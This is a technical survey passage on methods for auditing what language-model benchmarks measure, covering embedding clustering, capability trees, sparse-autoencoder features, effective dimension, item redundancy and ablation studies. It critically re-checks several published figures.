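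Analysing the text itself lets one audit cover every model tested on the benchmark, including models with private weights, and the benchmark's builders can run it before testing any model. The model used to read the text can also reveal that the benchmark omits a subject, such as Welsh, even if the tested model never learned it.

### Grouping items with embeddings

The simplest tool is a dense embedding. The auditor converts each item to a vector, clusters the vectors, and asks a language model to name each cluster from a few of its items. The auditor then counts the items under each name to get a rough summary of what the test set contains.

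Before clustering, many pipelines compress the vectors from hundreds of dimensions to a handful with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. Some then use HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, determines the number of clusters automatically and leaves isolated items out of every cluster. Leaving items out is awkward in an audit because unusual items still count towards the score. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a hierarchical method that assigns every item to a cluster. The method also penalises merging items from different categories of the original dataset, so that the clusters subdivide those categories. Gemini 3 Pro then names the skills that the questions and solutions in each cluster require.

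The auditor's choice of what to embed can matter as much as the clustering method. Embedding the text of the football-ticket problem may place it near other questions about football, but embedding a description of the skill it needs, such as "multiplying a price by a quantity", will place it near problems about trays of bread rolls.

A language model has to write the skill descriptions, and what it writes depends on whether it sees the solution. *SkillEval* (2026) had a model label the same questions with and without their solutions. It compared the labels by *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of words that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two runs on the questions alone scored 0.73, but labels written with and without the solution scored 0.37. The question-only labels were preferred in 59% of comparisons on MATH, while the solution-aware labels were preferred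 in 61% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A worked solution also shows only one way to solve a problem, so labels based on it may name skills that a model solving the problem another way never uses.

The auditor must also choose the number of clusters. A common guide is the *silhouette score*, which compares an item's average distance from the rest of its own cluster, $a$, with its average distance from the nearest other cluster, $b$:

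$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means the item is well inside its cluster, and a score near 0 means it could as easily belong to the neighbouring one. But *SkillEval* found that measures of cluster quality did not reliably indicate which clusters were useful for diagnosing models. The football questions in a mathematics test may form a compact cluster that has nothing to do with mathematics.

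Putting each item in a single cluster is also a problem, because many items need several skills. When *SkillEval* used only each item's main skill, 10 of its 100 skill groups were empty. Allowing several skills per item filled them all and raised the average group size from 95 items to 139.

### Trees of capabilities

A flat list of clusters has only one level of detail. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, arranged a benchmark's items in a tree instead, with broad capabilities near the root and narrow ones further out. Their method has four steps:

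1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reads each item with its correct answer and writes a phrase for the capability it needs, leaving out the item's particulars.
2. An embedding model converts each phrase to a vector.
3. K-means splits the items into between two and ten clusters, using whichever number has the highest silhouette score. It then splits each cluster in the same way, and so on down the tree.
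4. GPT-4o mini names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

None of this requires anything from the model under test. Its results are used only afterwards, to calculate its accuracy on each branch. To find weaknesses, the method tests whether accuracy on a branch is significantly below a threshold set by the user. It reports the branch only if every sub-branch with enough items is also below the threshold. This keeps it from reporting a weakness in algebra when the model is weak only in abstract algebra.

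On MATH, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Zeng and colleagues checked the weak areas of other models on items they had held back when building the tree. Accuracy was low on these items too, and lower than in the weak areas that two rival methods identified. A weakness that persists on new items is unlikely to be due to chance on a few questions. The team also generated training problems aimed at the weak areas, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.5 times as much accuracy on MATH from these as from problems aimed at mathematics in general.

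The number of weaknesses is harder to interpret. When Bohacek and colleagues ran the method on MATH, it found 71 in Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 42.7% of the problems, and only 4 in Gemma 2 2B, which solved 5.3%. Presumably a model that fails almost everywhere has few areas that stand out as worse than the rest.

Using the tree, Zeng and colleagues found a problem with Chatbot Arena itself. They ranked 64 models on each branch by users' votes and looked for branches where strong models did unexpectedly badly. On a branch named for "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication", two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. This made the researchers suspicious, and they found the explanation by reading the prompts. Many were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied to models that refused. None of this was apparent from the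 branch's name.

### The topic clusters behind Arena-Hard

Clustering can also help researchers choose items for a new benchmark. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 difficult prompts from 200,000 that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, and released the selection as Arena-Hard-Auto. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then embedded the rest and clustered them into 4,000 topics with UMAP and HDBSCAN.

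GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. Just over 500 topics remained. The team chose 250 of them at random and used two prompts from each in the benchmark.

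Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored highly, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. Each cluster could supply only two prompts, so no popular topic could fill the benchmark. But the filter had removed about seven-eighths of the topics, and the prompts were spread evenly over only those that remained. The 250 topics that supplied prompts are about 6% of the original 4,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects.

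They repeated the procedure on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. Model rankings on the selected prompts had a rank correlation of 0.92 with human voters' rankings, against 0.46 for the random prompts. This is good evidence for the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the clusters contributed, because the random prompts had gone through neither the clustering nor the quality filter. The filter alone might account for most of the gain.

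### Features from a fixed reader model

The labelled features of a reader model help explain why two items are close. Jiang and colleagues use Llama 3.3 70B as the reader and take each feature's maximum activation over a text's tokens. For most purposes, they then record only whether the text has the feature, meaning that the feature is active on at least one token.

#### Comparing datasets by feature frequency

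With yes-or-no features, comparing datasets is a matter of subtraction. If $n_A(c)$ of the $N_A$ texts in dataset $A$ have feature $c$, and $n_B(c)$ of the $N_B$ texts in dataset $B$ do, the difference in frequency is

$$\Delta_c = \frac{n_A(c)}{N_A} - \frac{n_B(c)}{N_B}$$

*Dataset diffing* ranks features by this difference. The start-of-text features that distort the coverage figures in Competency Gaps have a difference of zero, because they appear in every text in both datasets. A football feature present in 20% of a benchmark's items and 1% of a reference collection would stand out, with a difference of 19 percentage points.

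Differences in length can still distort the results. Suppose a feature is active by accident on one token in a thousand. It would appear in about 2.5% of 25-token items and about 39% of 500-token items. Two datasets with the same kind of content could therefore differ by 37 points because of length alone, so the method is safest when the texts are of similar length.

Jiang and colleagues tested diffing on two datasets whose differences they already knew. One contained chatbot responses that a language model had rewritten in 13 tones, and the other film descriptions sorted by genre. GPT-5 graded how well the five features with the largest differences matched the true tone or genre, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for no relation. Scores averaged 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. A feature for slang and informal speech matched the casual tone exactly, while "Will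 they/won't they writing tropes" was only related to romance.

GPT-5 could also do the task directly. When asked to describe the main difference between two sets of texts in a sentence, it scored 0.78 on tones and 0.90 on genres. The features did about as well on tones but clearly worse on genres. When the texts fit into a prompt and there are only two sets to compare, asking a good language model may be the better choice.

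The case for features is stronger when there are many datasets. In one experiment, the team looked for what distinguished each of three recent models' replies from those of nine others. Finding candidate differences took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and 25.3 and 27.5 million with two methods that relied on language models alone. For a comparison of just two models, the figures were 0.7 million against 1.7 and 1.3 million. These results are close to the two ends of the range that the team reports, a saving of 2 to 8 times. The saving grows because the reader model encodes each text once for all comparisons, whereas a language model has to read the texts again for each one. (Token counts are only a rough guide to price, which varies from model to model.)

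The differences the SAE found were also larger on average, according to a language model that checked them. But a large difference isn't always interesting. When the team told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its programming answers became more methodical, with more step-by-step analysis. They also became 18.8 points more likely to introduce the problem with the word "The".

#### Clustering on chosen features

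To cluster texts, Jiang and colleagues treat each one as a set of features and compare the sets by Jaccard similarity, counting shared features instead of shared words. They can also discard features irrelevant to their question.

| Item | Active features |
|---|---|
| Price of football tickets | football, clubs, money, multiplication |
| History of football clubs | football, clubs, dates |
| Number of rolls on a baker's trays | baking, multiplication |

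The ticket problem shares two of five features with the history question, a similarity of 0.4, and one of five with the baker's problem, a similarity of 0.2. An auditor using all the features would therefore group it with the history question. If the auditor keeps only the features about arithmetic, the ticket problem's similarity to the baker's problem rises to 1 and its similarity to the history question falls to 0. The auditor can't filter an ordinary embedding this way because its dimensions aren't labelled.

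The team tried this on 1,000 solutions from GSM8K. They kept the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning" and used them to divide the solutions into three clusters. For comparison, they also clustered the solutions with a dense embedding and with an embedding model instructed to represent the style of reasoning. To measure accuracy, they gave a language model the cluster descriptions and asked it to assign each solution to a cluster. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its solutions that the model assigned back to it.

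| Method | What the clusters had in common | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding | Time, distance and speed | 0.417 |
| | Costs, purchases and change | 0.938 |
| | Counting objects | 0.981 |
| Embedding with instructions | Time and duration | 0.515 |
| | Financial calculations | 0.978 |
| | Counting physical objects | 0.879 |
| Chosen SAE features | Procedures using "First" and "Then" | 0.753 |
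| | Explanations using "so" and "since" | 0.548 |
| | Direct calculation | 0.731 |

Both embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, even when the instructions specified something else. Only the SAE features grouped them by how they were written. The SAE clusters were less distinct, with an average accuracy of 0.68 against 0.78 and 0.79 for the embeddings, although the worst cluster came from the dense embedding. In the dense embedding's space, the SAE clusters were only slightly more compact than random groups, so an auditor using only that embedding would probably have missed them.

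"Style of reasoning" may be a generous description, however. Two of the three clusters are about connecting words, and a solution with "First" and "Then" may use the same arithmetic as one with "so". A word search could have sorted many of these solutions once somebody had thought to look for those words. The experiment shows that an auditor can steer the clustering away from subject matter, but not that the three groups test different abilities.

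Steering worked well on 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they dealt with the past, present or future. The SAE separated the paragraphs by each of these properties better than the embeddings did. Steering failed on real tweets, where the team found no set of features that recovered the known sentiment or emotion categories. One possible cause is that a dictionary may have many more features for sadness than for surprise, which would make two sad texts look quite different.

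#### The reader still matters

The results depend on the reader model's dictionary. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the diffing test with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the scores were notably worse, especially with 16,000 features rather than 65,000. The smaller dictionary had no feature whose label mentioned Croatian, which is probably part of why patterns planted in Croatian texts were not found with it. The reader can be a different model from the one being tested, as long as it has features for whatever the auditor hopes to find.

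A larger model also doesn't always help. The team compared SAEs for Llama 8B and 70B by labelling features from a few examples and checking how accurate the labels were on other texts. The larger model's labels were more accurate on chatbot replies, which resemble the SAEs' training data, but no better on biology abstracts or a general collection of text.

### What the tested model's own activations add

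Bohacek and colleagues found similar broad themes with Gemma's SAE and with Llama's own, which is some of the best evidence that the tested model is often unnecessary. They point out that the match was loose. They paired Llama's "Explaining time requirements and duration", for example, with Gemma's "Dates and numeric sequences", which is about a different aspect of time. Llama's dictionary is also 2.8 times as large as Gemma's. Much of what an audit finds about broad themes therefore seems to come from the text, although finer claims about single features depend on the model.

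The same team compared its features with the seven qualities from Arena-Hard-Auto using two methods. In one, a language model judged which items in each benchmark had each quality. In the other, a language model matched Llama features to the qualities, and the team averaged the coverage of the matched features. The two methods gave very different results, including for creativity and problem-solving.

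| Benchmark | Items judged to need creativity | Coverage of creativity features | Items judged to need problem-solving | Coverage of problem-solving features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | 1% | 0.98 | 99% | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | 0% | 0.06 | 99% | 0.03 |
| BBQ | 1% | 0.22 | 78% | 0.02 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 99% | 0.02 | 100% | 0.01 |

In the first three benchmarks, the features for creativity were at least twice as active as those for problem-solving, even though the language model rated almost no items as needing creativity and most as needing problem-solving. This is probably because features respond to what a text contains, while the model's ratings depend on what the task requires. A word problem about a girl selling lemonade has a character and a plot, but solving it takes no imagination. A few strong features can also raise an average considerably, and one creativity feature had a coverage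 of 13.62 on Vectara.

The judge isn't a reliable standard either. It marked 99% of CrowS-Pairs as needing creativity, and it's hard to see why, since the benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in the social group they mention. An auditor who wants to know what a task demands should still start with a method that examines the task itself, such as EvalTree's skill descriptions, and then read some of the items.

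Sparse features are better than dense embeddings at detecting behaviour in a text, such as repetition. Jiang and colleagues searched for replies where a model was stuck in a repetitive loop. A dense embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that kept repeating the same French phrase. Across their wider set of searches, combining the SAE's ranking with that of the strongest embedding method worked better than either alone, which suggests that each detects things the other misses.

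Skill trees and the tested model's features can also point to very different weaknesses in the same model. For DeepSeek's 8B model, EvalTree identified polynomial roots and systems of linear equations on MATH. Competency Gaps, which drew on all ten benchmarks, listed "boxed numerical answers in a mathematical context", "multi-digit numbers" and code blocks in C#. Bohacek and colleagues call the two views complementary. A teacher could plan a lesson around EvalTree's topics, while the Competency Gaps list might help to find a formatting problem that a tree of mathematical skills would not show.

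#### Approaches that differ from topics

Some recent results suggest that activations reveal more than text analysis does. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clustered a model's activations on mathematical problems into 225 groups. Only 36.9% of the groups were dominated by a single topic, compared with 81.8% when the researchers clustered the words of the same model's written reasoning. The 36.9% is inflated because GSM8K has only one topic label, so all 43 of its groups count as dominated by one topic. Without them, the figure is 22%. One language model judged that the problems within a group shared a solution approach in 82% of the activation groups, and a second judged that they did in 77%.

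*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) found a similar contrast when choosing training data. Clusters of text embeddings had silhouette scores below 0.25, which is often taken to mean that there is no substantial structure. When used for training, no cluster beat a random selection of similar size by as much as one percentage point. Skills derived from activations did considerably better.

These results seriously challenge the use of embeddings, but they are a much weaker challenge to a fixed reader model, which also uses activations. They would count against a fixed reader only if a second model's activations on the same texts failed to show the same groups. The text method in the mathematics study was also a weak baseline because it relied on word frequencies. A modern embedding of a description of each solution might have done better.

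The tested model's own activations have one clear advantage over the text, since they contain evidence of how the model handles an item. If the aim is to know whether a benchmark covers contract law, though, they add little that a good reader of the text couldn't provide.

Text analysis of either kind is also limited because items that look alike may test different abilities. Two prompts about tax law may favour different models if one requires a definition and the other a long calculation. The models' answers are the most direct evidence of such differences. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (2026) started with clusters of embedded prompts and adjusted them using models' results. On three collections of results, covering 11 to 16 models each, the adjusted clusters produced better model rankings than clusters based on embeddings alone.

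## The view that only answers and interventions show what a test measures

Web of Lies is a set of 250 short puzzles about who is telling the truth, each with the answer "Yes" or "No". It is part of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 models on BBH. One model, BgGPT, solved all 122 puzzles whose answer is "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer is "No". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the opposite. Their scores are close, at 48.8% and 51.2%, but they solved none of the same puzzles. Each model probably gave one answer to every puzzle.

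The puzzles all require the same skill and are worded similarly, so an embedding or a tree of capabilities would probably group them together. Sceptics of content audits base their view on cases like this. They hold that a test measures whatever makes some models succeed on it and others fail, and that researchers can find this out from the models' answers, or by changing a model and seeing how its score changes, but not from the items alone.

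Tests with very different content can also rank models similarly. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in 14 academic subjects, while BBH is made up of puzzles. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared the scores of 4,576 models on the two tests and found a rank correlation of 0.96. Within seven smaller groups of models, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.97.

What a test measures can change even when its text stays the same. An evaluator can score a multiple-choice test by checking which option letter a model assigns the highest probability, or which full answer. Luo and colleagues scored 17 models both ways on identical prompts. They then mapped the items, placing items close together if the same models tended to get them right. With letter scoring, neighbouring items were more likely to have the same correct letter. No analysis of the prompts could have found this increase. It was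 small, at 0.063 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that all neighbours share an answer.

A benchmark's name can also mislead. BBQ is one of the two benchmarks that Bohacek and colleagues used for social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ranked 53 models on dozens of benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Among their benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did.

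### Counting the independent signals in a table of scores

If two benchmarks always put models in the same order, the second adds nothing to the ranking. Sha and Zhao use a measure called *effective dimension* to estimate how many independent signals a set of scores contains. They start with a table that has a row for each task and a column for each model, and subtract each task's average so that its overall difficulty doesn't matter. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then breaks the table into independent patterns. The first pattern accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, the second for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variation that pattern $i$ accounts for, the effective dimension is

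$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The result is 1 if a single pattern accounts for all the variation in scores, and $K$ if $K$ patterns account for equal shares of it. For two benchmarks with equally spread scores and a correlation of $r$, the formula simplifies to $2/(1+r^2)$. Two uncorrelated benchmarks have an effective dimension of 2, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 1.6. BBH and MMLU-Pro have a correlation of 0.96, which gives an effective dimension of 1.04.

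Both benchmarks belong to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. The other four are MATH, GPQA, IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). Across all 4,576 models, the six scores had an effective dimension of 1.66. Leaving out MMLU-Pro changed this by less than 0.02, while leaving out IFEval changed it by 0.30, more than leaving out any other benchmark did.

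Sha and Zhao also had scores on 43 subtasks for 188 of the models, and these scores had an effective dimension of 4.5. The rise from 1.66 is partly due to the finer division, but the group of models also differs. The highest possible value rises from 6 to 43, so the effective dimension falls from 28% of the maximum to about 10%.

The overlap affects which model ranks first. An equal-weight average counts twice whatever BBH and MMLU-Pro share. The top model changed in 38% of 10,000 random weightings of the six benchmarks. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

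Topic labels are a poor guide to effective dimension. BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 programming tasks, many of which use well-known code libraries. Sha and Zhao took 100 tasks that all used one library, pandas, and found an effective dimension of about 18 across 153 models. For 100 tasks drawn from seven libraries, it was about 19. Across pairs of tasks, the number of shared libraries had a correlation of 0.06 with the similarity of the models' results. Shared libraries, differences in difficulty and differences in solution length together explained only 10.6% of the variation in that similarity.

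They attribute the remaining 89% to the logical structure of the tasks but did not measure it. Some of it must be due to chance. With 153 models, the correlation between two unrelated tasks would typically differ from zero by about 0.08, and the average correlation in BigCodeBench was only 0.13 in size. A list of libraries is also a crude description of a program, so these results are stronger evidence against topic labels than against richer descriptions of content, such as the shared features that *Qwen-Scope* uses to estimate redundancy.

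### Similar text and similar results

The same distinction applies to single items. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, define two kinds of redundancy between items $i$ and $j$:

$$T_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j \qquad\qquad R_{ij} = \rho(r_i, r_j)$$

*Text redundancy*, $T_{ij}$, compares the embeddings of the two texts, $e_i$ and $e_j$, as embedding clustering does. If the vectors have length 1, it is their cosine similarity. *Ranking redundancy*, $R_{ij}$, is the correlation $\rho$ between $r_i$ and $r_j$, where $r_i$ lists each model's result on item $i$, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

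An invented example with four models shows how the two can differ. Model A answers correctly, B always answers yes, C always answers no, and D is always wrong.

| Item | Answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann tells the truth. Bob says Ann lies. Does Bob tell the truth? | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Ann tells the truth. Bob says Ann tells the truth. Does Bob tell the truth? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
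| 3. Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Items 1 and 2 are puzzles with almost the same text, but their results are uncorrelated (correlation 0). Item 3 is a geography question, unrelated in subject to item 2, yet the two have identical results (correlation 1). An auditor comparing text would therefore treat item 2 as a near-copy of item 1, while an auditor comparing results would treat it as a copy of item 3.

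Wang and colleagues found pairs of both kinds. Their example of high text redundancy is a pair of word problems about three lockers. One gives the size of the smallest locker and asks for the largest, which requires multiplication, while the other starts from the largest and requires division. Their example of high ranking redundancy pairs a problem about gold and silver pesos with one about marks in a history test. They attribute the similar results to both problems needing several steps of arithmetic. That is plausible, but the two problems might also be about equally hard.

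Their method is meant to shrink a benchmark while still predicting the full score. It discards an item if either kind of redundancy with an earlier item is above a threshold. In the invented example, this would remove items 2 and 3, provided the two puzzles were similar enough to pass the text threshold. The remaining test would have no geography and no question whose answer is yes. Dropping items like these may do little harm to a prediction of the total score, but it can ruin the test's content validity.

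### Why correlated results may not mean one ability

Among children aged 5 to 15, height and reading ability are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but measuring a child's height does not test reading. The correlation would mostly disappear in a class of ten-year-olds. Size and recency play a similar role to age for language models, since larger and newer models tend to do better at almost everything.

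This effect can be large, as the three invented items show. Suppose an auditor adds nine models that get every item right and nine that get every item wrong. The correlation between the two puzzles rises from 0 to 0.82, although the puzzles and the original four models are unchanged.

General ability could also account for the leaderboard's low effective dimension. Suppose that 72% of the variation in each of six benchmarks' scores comes from one general ability, and the other 28% from a skill that only that benchmark tests. Every pair of benchmarks then has a correlation of 0.72, and the effective dimension is 1.67. That is almost the same as the leaderboard's figure, even though this imaginary suite tests seven different abilities. A low effective dimension therefore shows that the scores mostly move together in the sampled models, but not how many abilities the items require.

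Sha and Zhao also warn that two items with closely correlated results may still test distinct abilities. Their own figures depend on which models are included. The effective dimension of the six scores ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven groups of models. The correlation between MATH and MuSR was about +0.5 over all the models but −0.64 in the group of 188 models.

There is also no simple rule for which models to include. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied models that handle images as well as text. On MMBench, which tests many separate skills, the rankings for different skills were much more alike among the 50 weakest models than among the 50 strongest. The researchers suggest that weak models tend to improve at everything together, and recommend leaving out models that do badly across the board. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, however,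 Sha and Zhao found the highest effective dimension, 2.65, among the weakest models. It fell to 1.40 for fairly strong models and rose again to 2.52 for the strongest. Part of the high figure for the weakest models may be noise, since models that are close to guessing have partly random scores.

Noise generally makes high effective dimensions less reliable. BigCodeBench's full set of tasks has an effective dimension of 29, but only eight of its patterns were stronger than those in randomly shuffled results. When Sha and Zhao split the models into two halves and compared the patterns, only the first was clearly the same in both, and the second was borderline. They therefore treat effective dimension as an upper limit.

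The same objection weakens the finding about BBQ. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, and they list this as a limitation. Accuracy on BBQ might correlate with accuracy on reasoning benchmarks because BBQ items require careful reasoning, or because more capable models score higher on both. The example about Maria and John makes the first explanation believable, but that argument relies on the text of the item.

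Zhang and colleagues also used results and content together. They compared scores on four benchmarks of visual mathematics and found that MathVista agreed least with the rest. To find out why, they had to read its questions, and they found that 30% to 40% were outside traditional mathematics, including general questions about pictures. When they removed the general questions, MathVista's rankings came much closer to those of the other three.

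Results also can't show that a topic is missing, because a test produces no scores for questions it doesn't include. For example, SWE-Bench results don't show that the benchmark includes no compilers.

### Switching off an ability

Correlations between models can't show which parts of a single model its score depends on. An experiment can, at least in principle. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, disabled parts of a model that seemed to matter for a particular ability and measured how much its benchmark scores fell. Their method has five steps:

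1. They defined ten abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence. Six are kinds of reasoning: analogical, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal. The others are common sense about causes, recall of facts from a passage, recall of long-term knowledge, and understanding how things in a text are related.
2. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability, all with four options.
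3. For each ability, they estimated how much every parameter in the model mattered to those questions.
4. They made a copy of the model for each ability and set its most important parameters to zero. They chose the top 1.024% of the parameters in the MLP parts of the layers, which is about 58 million numbers in Llama 3.1 8B.
5. They ran the original model and the ten damaged copies on ten well-known benchmarks.

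The third step uses the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes when a parameter changes slightly. If $L$ is the error on the questions for ability $a$, the importance of parameter $\theta_j$ is

$$I_j^a = \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} \cdot \theta_j \right|$$

This approximates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero. It treats each parameter separately, so it can miss effects that appear only when many change at once.

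The *Ability Impact Score* is the share of a model's performance above chance that it loses when an ability is removed. If $P_b$ is the original model's accuracy on benchmark $b$, $P_b^a$ is the accuracy of the copy without ability $a$, and $P_b^{\text{chance}}$ is what guessing would achieve, then

$$\text{AIS}_b^a = \frac{P_b - P_b^a}{P_b - P_b^{\text{chance}}}$$

Llama 3.1 8B solved 77.3% of the GSM8K problems, and the copy without the parameters for quantitative reasoning solved 74.22%. Chance is zero because models write their own answers, so the score is (0.773 − 0.7422) / 0.773 = 0.040.

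But the published score for this combination is 0.060. Kim and colleagues give both accuracies and impact scores for four combinations, and the formula reproduces none of the four scores.

| Benchmark | Ability removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score from the formula | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.773 | 0.742 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| GSM8K | Recall from a passage | 0.773 | 0.735 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
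| Natural Questions | Quantitative reasoning | 0.179 | 0.136 | 0.241 | 0.070 |
| Natural Questions | Recall from a passage | 0.179 | 0.120 | 0.328 | 0.088 |

The published scores show the two benchmarks depending on these abilities to a similar degree, but the formula shows Natural Questions depending on them more than six times as much as the other. Comparisons between benchmarks are therefore unreliable. The order of abilities within a benchmark is more trustworthy, because the scores and the formula give the same order in both cases that can be checked.

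GSM8K, which people usually treat as a test of mathematics, depended most on long-term knowledge (0.091) and understanding relationships in a text (0.087). Quantitative reasoning, at 0.060, tied with spatial reasoning for sixth place out of ten. This ranking could be real, since a grade-school word problem may take more effort to understand than to calculate. But the gap between first and sixth place amounts to at most 32 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, and the scores come with no margin of error.

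Kim and colleagues' evidence that irrelevant abilities can hurt performance is weaker still. They report that removing some of these abilities raised accuracy by one or two percentage points on LogiQA, a test of logic, and similarly on WinoGrande. But their published scores imply much smaller gains, of less than 0.8 points on LogiQA and less than 0.1 on WinoGrande.

### Does the ablation remove the ability it names?

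Kim and colleagues checked their method in two ways. First, ten volunteers, mostly graduate students and young researchers, each read 50 of the machine-written questions and chose which of the ten abilities each question needed. They picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time, ranging from 74% to 100% across abilities. Second, the team compared zeroing only MLP parameters with zeroing the most important parameters anywhere in the model. Zeroing parameters anywhere cut GSM8K accuracy to about 9% and left the model writing repetitive nonsense, while zeroing only MLP parameters left it fluent.

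These checks show that the questions look right to people and that the damage is moderate, but not that the damage is specific. The first check also relies on people's judgement of the questions' text, which sceptics consider insufficient evidence. A question that looks like a test of deduction may be answerable in some other way, particularly when the model only has to choose among four options.

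Another reason for doubt is that all ten sets of questions are multiple-choice and have the same author. Parameters that help a model read such a question and pick an option could rank highly for every ability, and zeroing them would weaken a much broader ability than deduction or arithmetic. The results for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, fit this explanation. Its impact scores are nearly the same for all ten abilities, from 0.092 to 0.132. Kim and colleagues conclude that programming needs a wide range of skills, but the same general damage to all ten copies would produce similar scores. In the method's favour, the team reports that the important parameters formed distinct clusters, and says that some overlap between abilities is natural.

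They also present agreement between models as evidence. They profiled Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of similar size and compared the profiles using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64, and they note that every comparison was above 0.5. But 0.5 is not the baseline for unrelated profiles. If ten scores run evenly from 0 to 9 in one profile and from 9 to 0 in another, the two profiles rank the abilities in opposite orders, yet the published formula also gives them a similarity of 0.64.

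Zeroing the same number of parameters at random would not be a sufficient control, because most parameters matter little to any task. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) used a control of this kind. It identified neurons (single units inside the MLP parts) that were important for GSM8K or for ARC, a set of school science questions. Switching off either group did far more harm than switching off random neurons. But switching off the ARC neurons also significantly lowered the score on GSM8K, while switching off the GSM8K neurons had little effect on ARC. The ARC neurons therefore passed the random control without being specific to science questions.

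A better control compares the damage across tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the 0.1% of neurons that matter most for one task and disrupts them while the model does a different one. It gives these neurons the values they take on an altered version of the input, rather than setting them to zero, so they stay within their normal range. If abilities are separate in the model, the damage should be greater on tasks from the same domain than on tasks from other domains.

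The materials for a similar test of Benchmark Profiling already exist. Each of the ten damaged copies could be tested on all ten abilities, with questions that were not used to estimate the parameters' importance. If the labels are right, each copy should lose most on the ability its missing parameters are supposed to support. If the copy without "quantitative reasoning" did as badly on trivia as on arithmetic, its result on GSM8K would be weak evidence of how much mathematics the benchmark requires.

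## Whether shared features predict shared results

If SAE features describe what a benchmark exercises, they should help predict how models perform on it. When a benchmark's items keep activating the same features, a few items should be enough to rank models. Two benchmarks that activate the same features should also rank models similarly. *Qwen-Scope*, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in May 2026, tested both predictions.

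Reliably predicting results from shared features would save a lot of computing. Researchers who use results to work out how far they can shorten a benchmark must first run many models on every item. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, points out that methods based on representations of the items don't need these runs.

### A redundancy score from features

For each item $x$, the Qwen team passes the activation at the last token through an SAE and records the set $F(x)$ of active features. The feature set $F(D)$ of a benchmark $D$ is the union of these sets over all its items. The released SAEs keep only the 50 or 100 largest values at each token, so an item contributes at most that many features, however long it is. The team calls each feature a "micro-capability".

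The next step is to see how quickly a random selection of items uses up the benchmark's features. If $S$ is a random subset of $n$ items, the expected coverage is

$$c_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|F(S)|}{|F(D)|}\right]$$

Plotting $c_n$ against $n$ gives a curve that ends at 1, when the subset is the whole benchmark. For a benchmark of $N$ items, *feature redundancy* is

$$\hat{R}(D) = \frac{1}{|F(D)|}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

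Three invented items with the feature sets {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3} together activate three features. Any single item covers 2/3 of them. The pair of identical items also covers 2/3, and the other two pairs cover all three features, so the average coverage for pairs is 8/9. The full set of items has a coverage of 1. The redundancy is the average of these three coverages, (2/3 + 8/9 + 1) / 3, or about 0.85.

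Duplicating each of the three items raises the score to 1.81. The measure is therefore sensitive to repetition, unlike the coverage figures in Competency Gaps, and it can exceed 1.

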